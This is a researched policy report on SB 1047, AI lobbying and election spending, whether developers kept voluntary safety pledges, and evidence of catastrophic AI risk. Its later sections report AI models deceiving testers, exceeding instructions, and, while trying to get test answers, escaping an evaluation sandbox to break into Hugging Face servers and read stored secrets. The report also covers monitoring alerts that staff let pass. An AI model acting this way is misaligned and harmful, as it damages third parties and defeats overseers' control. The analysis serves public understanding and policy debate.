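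Amodei changed his position in June 2026. He still thought transparency had been the right approach in 2024, but wrote that "now the risks are clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how serious a threat frontier models posed to cybersecurity. He wanted compulsory testing by qualified third parties for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

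Lawfare advises some scepticism about Amodei's views on AI policy because he has "significant skin in the game". But his change of mind shows that someone who favours narrower rules first can come to support stricter ones because of what a model can do, without waiting for a catastrophe. Neither Anthropic's letters nor the academics' proposal had said in advance how capable a model would have to be to justify stricter rules. Without an agreed trigger, opponents of regulation can always ask for more evidence, and the response may come late. Amodei feared that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

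## Who campaigned on each side

When SB 1047 reached the Assembly's privacy committee in June 2024, the committee's analysis, *SB 1047*, listed 39 organisations in support, 19 against and four whose position depended on amendments. Several of the busiest campaigners, including Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and the Future of Life Institute, are not on that list.

### The coalition for the bill

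In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that helps write it and then campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, and Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, credits them with many of the bill's specifics and much of its support.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, who also advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Its main known backer, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that gives away mostly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The second sponsor, Economic Security California Action, belongs to a group that campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against concentrated corporate power. Another Facebook co-founder, Chris Hughes,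 helped start the group. The third sponsor, Encode Justice, is a youth movement.

For people with little interest in bioweapons, the bill offered CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. In its letter to the committee, the Action Fund said the bill would level "the playing field for academics and startups" as well as reduce severe risks. About a dozen of the 39 registered supporters were AI safety research groups or student societies. The rest included small AI companies, the Latino Community Foundation and SEIU California, a large service workers' union.

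SAG-AFTRA, the film and television actors' union, is funded by its members' dues. It joined the campaign for SB 1047 late, urging Governor Newsom in September to sign the bill. He vetoed it twelve days after signing two narrower union-backed bills on digital copies of performers.

The Future of Life Institute also backed the bill. Its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who in 2021 gave it tokens then worth about $665 million. Landon Klein, the institute's director of US policy, told Pluribus News that the venture capital industry had activated a network of AI companies, and that the resulting opposition campaign was out of proportion to public opinion.

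In Britain the non-profit ControlAI pressed for binding rules much stricter than SB 1047. *A Narrow Path*, the plan it published in October 2024, set out measures meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. The King's Speech that July had named no AI bill, so ControlAI's campaign led to no British law that year.

The sponsors achieved more, helping to get a bill through both houses despite opposition from most of the industry, though the governor vetoed it. Two of them, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, the narrower 2025 bill that became law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition to that bill when its *SB 53* analysis went to print.

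### The business opposition

The California Chamber of Commerce wrote to the committee on behalf of a coalition of trade associations. The registered opponents included groups for insurers, land title companies, fuel retailers and firms that install roadworks barriers. Few of their members would train a frontier model, but in its letter the Chamber raised a concern common to many businesses about being liable for what other people do with a product.

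The Chamber can point to two changes in the text. It objected that developers had to claim the June draft's exemption for safe models before training, when there was nothing yet to test. The committee quoted this objection and deleted the exemption. This left every developer of a covered model with the full set of duties, which the Chamber did not want. The committee also quoted the Chamber's complaint about the "full shutdown" rule and rewrote the definition, but the change did not satisfy critics.

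Three technology associations opposed the bill alongside it:

- TechNet's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, according to The Nation (2024). It argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety.
- The Chamber of Progress told the committee that the bill treated the largest existing models, and models built on them, too favourably and would "entrench the largest incumbent players".
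- The Computer and Communications Industry Association represents large internet companies, including Google and Meta.

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned publicly against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, which manages $42 billion of assets, ran a website with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, warned on a podcast that other states would follow California's precedent. Y Combinator, which gives young companies money and training in return for stakes, organised the start-up founders' letter. Both presented themselves as defenders of small firms, but both also owned stakes in OpenAI, Transformer reported.

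The AI Alliance, led by Meta and IBM, argued on behalf of open-weight developers. Alliance for the Future, a small Washington group formed in early 2024 to resist what it saw as panic about AI, urged people to oppose the bill. Neither group had registered with the committee by June, and neither obviously influenced any amendment.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Goldman that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive. It is harder to establish whether it caused the veto. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* states that Newsom vetoed the bill partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists. Chris Lehane,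 OpenAI's political strategy chief, told Politico that governors are "incredibly important" because so many bills get through the legislature. Newsom's spokesperson replied that no single stakeholder engineers the governor's decisions on AI.

Newsom's veto message doesn't settle whether the opponents' campaign persuaded him. His worry about innovation came straight from their letters. His first objection, that the bill ignored smaller models, did not come from the letters, and a company trying to avoid regulation would not usually ask for a law that covers more developers.

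### What the lobbying cost

Federal law requires lobbyists to report their spending, and the research group OpenSecrets adds up the reports. It counted 648 companies that lobbied on AI in 2024, up 41% from 458 in 2023 (*AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty*, 2025). OpenAI spent at least $1.13 million on lobbying in 2024, about three times the $380,000 it spent in 2023, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*.

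The Center for AI Policy was a small lobby group for stricter rules. According to Legis1, it reported spending $531,720 on lobbying across eight filings between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025, less than half of what OpenAI spent in 2024 alone. Microsoft spent nearly $20 million from 2023 onwards, but that total covered every issue it lobbied on, from taxes to defence contracts.

In California, CalMatters (2024) calculated from state filings that companies, unions and non-profits spent nearly $168 million on lobbying between July and September 2024, the quarter in which the legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. CalMatters attributed this record total mainly to large technology and oil companies. The total covers every bill before the legislature, and the cost of the campaign against SB 1047 can't be determined from the filings because companies report which bills they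 lobbied on but not how much they spent on each.

Much of the work on both sides was explaining AI to the people who had to vote on it. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist for the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called this "the primary thing that we do" in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told the same outlet that this work is effective because it builds trust without asking for a vote on a particular bill. The side with more staff can do more of it, and counting letters or amendments would not reveal the difference.

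Spending on AI lobbying kept growing after the veto. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

### Two accusations about motive

Each side accused the other of being a front. Someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives great weight to the risk of human extinction. The list included groups funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, replied, "EA just doing EA things." The implication was that a few rich men had paid to create the appearance of a public movement.

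Supporters replied that the opposition argued on behalf of start-ups but served the interests of large companies. Transformer reported that every major AI developer was either lobbying against SB 1047 or belonged to an association that was, though it added that members don't necessarily share all of their association's views.

The facts behind both accusations are largely correct, but they don't settle what motivated either side. Open Philanthropy funded the parent organization of a sponsor, and AI safety groups formed the core of the coalition. Large developers paid dues to associations that fought the bill.

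Moskovitz and Tallinn's donations are evidence that they believed AI could kill everyone, not that they stood to profit, because a donor with that belief will fund people who share it. Both men had invested in Anthropic, which opponents could cite as a financial motive, but SB 1047 would have bound Anthropic too, and the company spent the summer asking the legislature to weaken it. The donors also did not control the whole coalition, since SEIU California and SAG-AFTRA did not need their money.

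The opponents' financial interest was more direct, since large developers would have borne the bill's costs. But the developers' associations did not always take the same position as their members. TechNet opposed the bill, while Anthropic, one of its members, eventually gave it cautious support. A Microsoft lobbyist told The Nation that the company was officially neutral, though it preferred a national law. The barrier contractors who opposed the bill had no frontier models of their own.

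Neither side had to publicly disclose all of its funding, because American non-profits of this kind do not have to publish their donors' names and trade associations do not have to publish how much each member pays. OpenAI later subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, who had moved from the Action Fund to Encode, over his work on SB 53.

### Money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025 the industry's supporters launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish critics and reward allies in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

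Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards, followed within months. Its central non-profit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million by April.

By then, each of the two accusations made in 2024 applied to the other side. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Leading the Future's main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March. Four people gave $75 million of it: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Public First depended heavily on Anthropic, a frontier developer. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Public First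 Action $40 million in total. The company stipulated that its gifts could not pay for election work, but they could still free up the group's other money for it.

A third set of groups, which Gage calls AI populists, wanted to make the industry's donations a liability for any candidate who benefited from them. All three sets of groups competed in a general election for the first time in the 3 November midterms.

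| Groups | Known backers | Results in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future network | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost its competitive races and won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First network | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

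The most expensive fight was earlier, in the June Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that an early attack ad claimed laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally.

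Elsewhere the advertisements often had nothing to do with AI. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement in the study promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Voters could not have learned from these advertisements what the sponsors wanted from Congress.

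Some of the spending was also hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

After the New York primary the networks became cautious. Sledge found that by late October they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts two more competitive defeats, in Montana and North Carolina, but *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) treats South Carolina as the only competitive race the network entered.

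According to Gage, industry super PACs spent $27.9 million on the midterms and their opponents spent $44.4 million. Stan, using a different tracker, reports a slightly higher combined total of $79 million. The safety groups had far less money than the industry for lobbying in 2024, but they outspent it in the midterms, though Leading the Future still had more than $20 million in the bank.

Party affiliation explains most of the results, so they are weak evidence of voters' views on AI regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress and gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives. Public First backed candidates of both parties with the same aims, and the Democrats it backed won while most of the Republicans lost. If its money or message had been decisive, those Republicans should have done better. Nine of the ten candidates the populists targeted were also Republicans.

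Win rates are a poor guide because a super PAC can raise its own by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake claimed success in 86 of its 93 races, but White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Hashim concludes that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures, but The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But people can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without supporting safety tests for frontier models.

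The elections may still matter for binding obligations, because legislators now fear the industry's money less. Hashim expects this to help a strong federal law, which would still need President Trump's signature. Scott Wiener, whom Public First had supported, won the San Francisco seat in Congress long held by Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. Leading the Future described its work as a "multi-cycle effort" and looked ahead to 2028, but OpenAI's Sam Altman had admitted in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

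### The lawsuit against five developers

Nine days after the elections, a group of non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The group included Public Citizen, a consumer organisation that had also criticised the super PACs. The non-profits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported that month.

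The case relies on California's existing laws against unfair business practices, so it needs no new statute. The plaintiffs cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity as evidence. Those warnings helped the safety campaigners in 2024, when Wiener used the developers' statements about weapons to answer the charge that he was speculating. They may be less useful in court, because a judge would have to decide that building a dangerous technology is an unfair business practice, which is a much larger step than accepting that the danger exists.

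The plaintiffs are asking for far more than SB 1047 would have required. They also named Anthropic as a defendant, although it had paid for much of the campaign for stronger safeguards.

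## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

A law that repeats AI companies' safety promises adds little if the companies keep them anyway, but it can hold companies to a promise they would otherwise drop once it became expensive. In 2024 both sides relied mostly on predictions about what companies would do, because the White House pledge was about a year old and the Seoul pledge was not yet due.

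### Early access for the British institute

The first apparent failure to keep a commitment came in April 2024. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the UK's AI Safety Institute test its models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without giving the institute any time to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American regulations. Other company sources worried about leaks of trade secrets and slower releases.

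The newsletter concluded that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. The center's lobbying arm was sponsoring SB 1047 at the time. The conclusion also assumes that the companies had promised access, which is not certain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced at Bletchley that governments and companies would test new models together before release. China Daily reported that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, wrote that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", but it also cited sources close to the companies who said the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the tests.

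The UK government's official statement partly supports Meta's answer. It says governments have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test models "developed within their countries", although it also recognises the responsibility of governments wherever companies deploy those models. However, as one reader of the newsletter pointed out, none of the companies had told Politico that there was no agreement. There was probably an informal understanding with no settled terms, and three companies had not honoured its spirit. This is poor evidence that they broke their word, though it strongly suggests that outsiders cannot hold anyone to such a loose promise.

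Access then improved without a British law. In May 2024 the British AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* described tests on one frontier model before deployment and "real engagement" from the leading companies. Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* in Communications of the ACM. By November the British institute had tested 16 models, according to Hersey's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (2024). A parliamentary answer from October 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the total at over 30.

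These totals combine tests done before and after release, so they don't show how often the institute tested a model before release. In May 2026 a minister told Parliament, in an exchange on *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment, including on Anthropic's Mythos model. "Engaged" may mean less than a full test. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the companies can stop cooperating whenever they like, and that the institute cannot require changes to a model or block its release.

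### Scoring the White House pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on whether companies kept the White House pledge. It scored 16 companies, the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The scoring broke the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, such as whether a company tests its models internally for dangerous abilities. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

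The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
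| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The score for marking content is high partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, still the best result in the table.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17% or 23% depending on the software company Palantir's score. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among eleven companies with no points, which gives the lower average, but give it full marks in their detailed scores. Weight security matters a great deal for catastrophic risk because a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

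A zero means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. A developer with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores the same as one with no security, and it may have good reason not to publish, since a detailed description could help an attacker. The rubric can also be too generous. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The pledge's vague wording made scoring harder. Two researchers scored each item independently, and they initially agreed on only 76% of the items.

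Public reporting is the fairest test because the companies had promised to publish, so a failure to do so counts against them. Only Anthropic earned full marks. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published the results of safety evaluations. Some of the others may have had no model powerful enough for the pledge to cover. Even so, the companies were much better at publishing information that helps sell a model, such as its capabilities, than information that might deter customers.

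The overall average understates how well the largest developers did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are much closer to the group that SB 1047 would have covered. Some of the other ten mostly did not develop their own models, so promises to protect model weights had little relevance to them. The scores also cannot show what any company would have done without signing.

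### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul pledge is easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the summit in France in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, contained twelve frameworks in March 2025. Ten came from the 16 original signatories, though xAI's was only a draft. The other two came from Nvidia and the start-up Magic, which were among four companies that joined later.

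Eight of the twenty signatories had not done what they promised. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax had published nothing that METR counted. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a plan for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on a user's own device. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the number of companies with policies that counted was still twelve in December 2025. Most of the leading Western developers had kept this promise, at least roughly on time, and the companies that missed the deadline had not caught up nine months later.

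The requirement to publish a framework was easy to meet because the pledge left most of the content to the company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so even the highest scorer could have done much better using known methods.

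These low scores don't show that companies broke the Seoul pledge, because the pledge never required them to meet the standards of a nuclear plant, and Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promised, not what the companies did. More relevant here, they found that it would be hard to catch a company breaking its own framework. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A developer that promises to consider a pause keeps its promise even if it considers one and decides against it. It is also often unclear who has the final say, and no company scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

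### Late reports and rewritten frameworks

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). The company published the safety report after the model's release. Signatories had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, so whether the delay was a breach depends on whether the report was due on the day of release. A late report can still help researchers, but not people who had to decide at launch whether the model was safe enough to use. No British law set a deadline or gave the lawmakers anything to enforce, so they could only write an open letter.

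A company can also change the promise itself. Anthropic's original framework committed the company to pausing development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 and cited collective action problems, much as supporters of binding rules had predicted. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step seems large enough to justify stopping.

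It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke the Seoul pledge. By giving up its commitment to pause, Anthropic seems to have abandoned the promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too risky. But the pledge also allowed signatories to change their approach if they explained why, and Anthropic did. A company can therefore withdraw the pledge's most important promise and still comply with its wording.

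According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic released the first version of its framework in September 2023, revised it three times by the end of 2025, and revised it five more times from February 2026. Not every revision weakens a policy, and a framework that never changed would soon be out of date. But Rost notes that outside observers judged a May 2025 revision to have weakened several commitments, and no external body could demand an explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that some other commitments had weakened without clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily distinguish such weakening from sensible updating unless companies publish a log of changes with reasons.

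The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions of their frameworks, although these still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so one would expect it to grade companies harshly. The index also notes that the improvements came as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, so by 2026 a better framework was no longer clear evidence of what companies do voluntarily.

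### Releases that companies restricted or cancelled

Companies have also made sacrifices for safety. In May 2025, the same month as the disputed revision, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft of its weights and against users who try to trick the model into giving dangerous help. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections. According to Zhang and colleagues, it added them as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold in its framework.

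In a more expensive decision, OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what testers asked of it without asking for further instructions. OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

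This is the best single piece of evidence that a leading developer will hold back a finished model without a regulator's order, and opponents of new laws can fairly cite it. OpenAI was releasing models every few weeks, but it gave up one it had expected to be better than anything it sold.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weaker evidence that companies keep their pledges on catastrophic risk. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The faults OpenAI described were deception and overstepping instructions, so the decision may have come from a different internal standard. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for it, since those faults would have hurt paying customers, who do not want an assistant that opens applications without permission. That reason would have been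 weaker if the model had been reliable for customers but also good at helping a stranger design a pathogen. California's law on safety frameworks was also in force by then, so the decision was not made in a purely voluntary system.

When a voluntary commitment becomes inconvenient, a company may publish a report late, rewrite its framework or cancel a release. These cases matter because keeping an easy promise is little evidence of whether a law is necessary. Suppose a developer tests 20 models and 18 stay far below its danger thresholds. Only the other two, which cross a threshold, test its commitment. The developer cancels one, then relaxes the threshold and releases the other.

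promises kept across all models: 19 of 20 = 95%

promises kept when it was costly: 1 of 2 = 50%

An opponent of regulation could quote the first figure and a supporter the second, and both would be correct, but only the second predicts what the developer will do with a dangerous model. The public record for 2025 and 2026 contains only a handful of cases where keeping a commitment was costly, too few to estimate a rate for any company. Companies kept their commitments in some of these cases and broke them in others. The record is also incomplete. The public learned about the GPT-6.1 Astra decision after a newspaper reported it, and other companies may have dropped models, or released ones that failed a test, without disclosing it.

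### The record that would settle the question

In May 2024, a committee of British MPs asked the government for something close to the record needed to judge whether developers keep their commitments. It wanted to know which models the institute had tested before release, what the tests had found, whether developers had made changes or refused to, and which developers had denied access and why, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The government replied in January 2025 that many of the details were commercially sensitive, according to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*. A year later, a parliamentary question on *Artificial Intelligence* asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the kind of early access that Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. The minister declined to provide "a running commentary".

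A fuller record would have an entry for every frontier model, including those that a company cancelled or used only internally. Each entry would need to show:

- which version of the framework applied when testing began, and any changes before release;
- the test results, and whether they crossed a threshold;
- what the company did in response, and what it cost in time or sales;
- when outside testers got access, and what they recommended;
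- the dates of the release and of the safety report.

An independent body would have to check the entries against the company's internal documents, since a company that had ignored a bad result would be unlikely to disclose that it had done so. The case for turning the pledges into law would be much weaker if the record showed that developers regularly held back or restricted models that crossed a threshold, even when a rival was about to release its own. It would be much stronger if the record showed that developers tended to change thresholds shortly before a model would have crossed them.

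Companies could publish most of this without a law requiring it. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of any future pledge report within about six months on how they have met each commitment. They single out a page where Anthropic lists its commitments and the actions it has taken on each, and they recommend that other developers do the same, though the page is Anthropic's own account of its conduct.

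## Whether the danger was known well enough to legislate

A broken safety promise matters most if frontier models could help someone kill large numbers of people or cripple a power grid. Opponents of SB 1047 argued that there was little evidence that models could do this, that nobody knew how to test for the ability, and that training computation was a poor guide to which models were dangerous. Since then, the evidence of danger has become much stronger, but tests and compute thresholds have become less reliable.

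### The evidence in 2024

Two experiments published in January 2024 examined whether chatbots could help people create biological weapons. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists, all with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants wrote answers about different stages of creating a biological threat, and outside specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

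On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain both. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". But a trial of 100 people could detect only very large effects, so it could not rule out a moderate one.

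The research organisation RAND asked 15 teams of three to plan a biological attack. All the teams had internet access, and some also had a chatbot. The evaluators thought none of the plans was likely to succeed and found no significant difference between teams with and without chatbots. RAND concluded that language models did not increase the risk of such an attack.

Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought RAND and OpenAI might both have overstated their results. RAND had tested planning and OpenAI had tested finding information, but neither had tested whether anyone could make a weapon. He also described the objection that GPT-4's effect would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had not applied a stricter threshold. Researchers often use a stricter threshold when they compare many outcomes, since 25 comparisons at the usual 5% level produce about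 one false alarm by chance. But it also makes a real effect easier to miss, which is the worse mistake in a safety test.

In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim report for governments with contributions from 75 experts, found "no strong evidence" that existing systems posed a biological weapons risk and no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyberattacks. The experts broadly agreed that the models of the time could not escape human control, but disagreed about whether later ones might, how soon, and how hard that would be to prevent.

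These findings support Congresswoman Lofgren's claim that there was little evidence of catastrophic risk from the models of 2024, but nobody could yet run a trial on the larger models that SB 1047 would have covered. The same interim report projected that, if trends continued, some models would use 40 to 100 times as much training computation by the end of 2026 as the largest published in 2023, with methods 3 to 20 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 120 to 2,000 times. A trial of GPT-4 was therefore weak evidence for either side about models that far ahead of it.

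### Stronger evidence since

A 2025 RAND paper by different researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion from RAND's earlier trial. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) used examples of what models could do to argue that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". Such examples show what a model can explain, but a randomised trial better measures how much help it adds beyond a search engine.

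Developers also changed their conduct. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Anthropic took precautions with Claude Opus 4 for the same reason. These tests did not show that the danger existed, but the companies accepted the burden of guarding against a risk that some opponents of SB 1047 had dismissed as science fiction.

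The clearest evidence concerns computer security. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, the models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), they were trying to get the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 passwords, keys and other stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

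The breach caused far less than the $500 million of damage in SB 1047's definition of critical harm. It is still strong evidence of capability, because the models carried out the kind of sophisticated attack for which the experts had found no substantial evidence two years earlier. It also shows that a developer can lose control of a model during a test, even if the model has no goal of escaping or doing harm. It is weaker evidence of what customers could do with a released product, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its public products.

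OpenAI's staff had missed chances to stop it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had noticed agents going online without permission. The argument that legislation was premature is weakest against a rule that makes a company follow a written plan for such alerts, because that rule does not depend on a mature science of AI testing.

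SB 1047 would have covered only part of this problem. It would have required developers to assess a model before using it, but not when the use was reasonable evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. If the models were large enough to be covered, OpenAI would have had to secure them and be able to shut them down, and the 72-hour reporting rule might also have applied.

In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reported. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Evidence of danger can therefore exist for months before anyone outside a company,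 or even inside it, knows about it.

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between legislating too early and too late an "evidence dilemma". No catastrophe occurred in the 22 months between Newsom's veto and the Hugging Face breach, which supports the case for waiting. But the models in that breach were looking for test answers, and Hugging Face's security team caught them. An attacker could have used similar abilities to cause damage.

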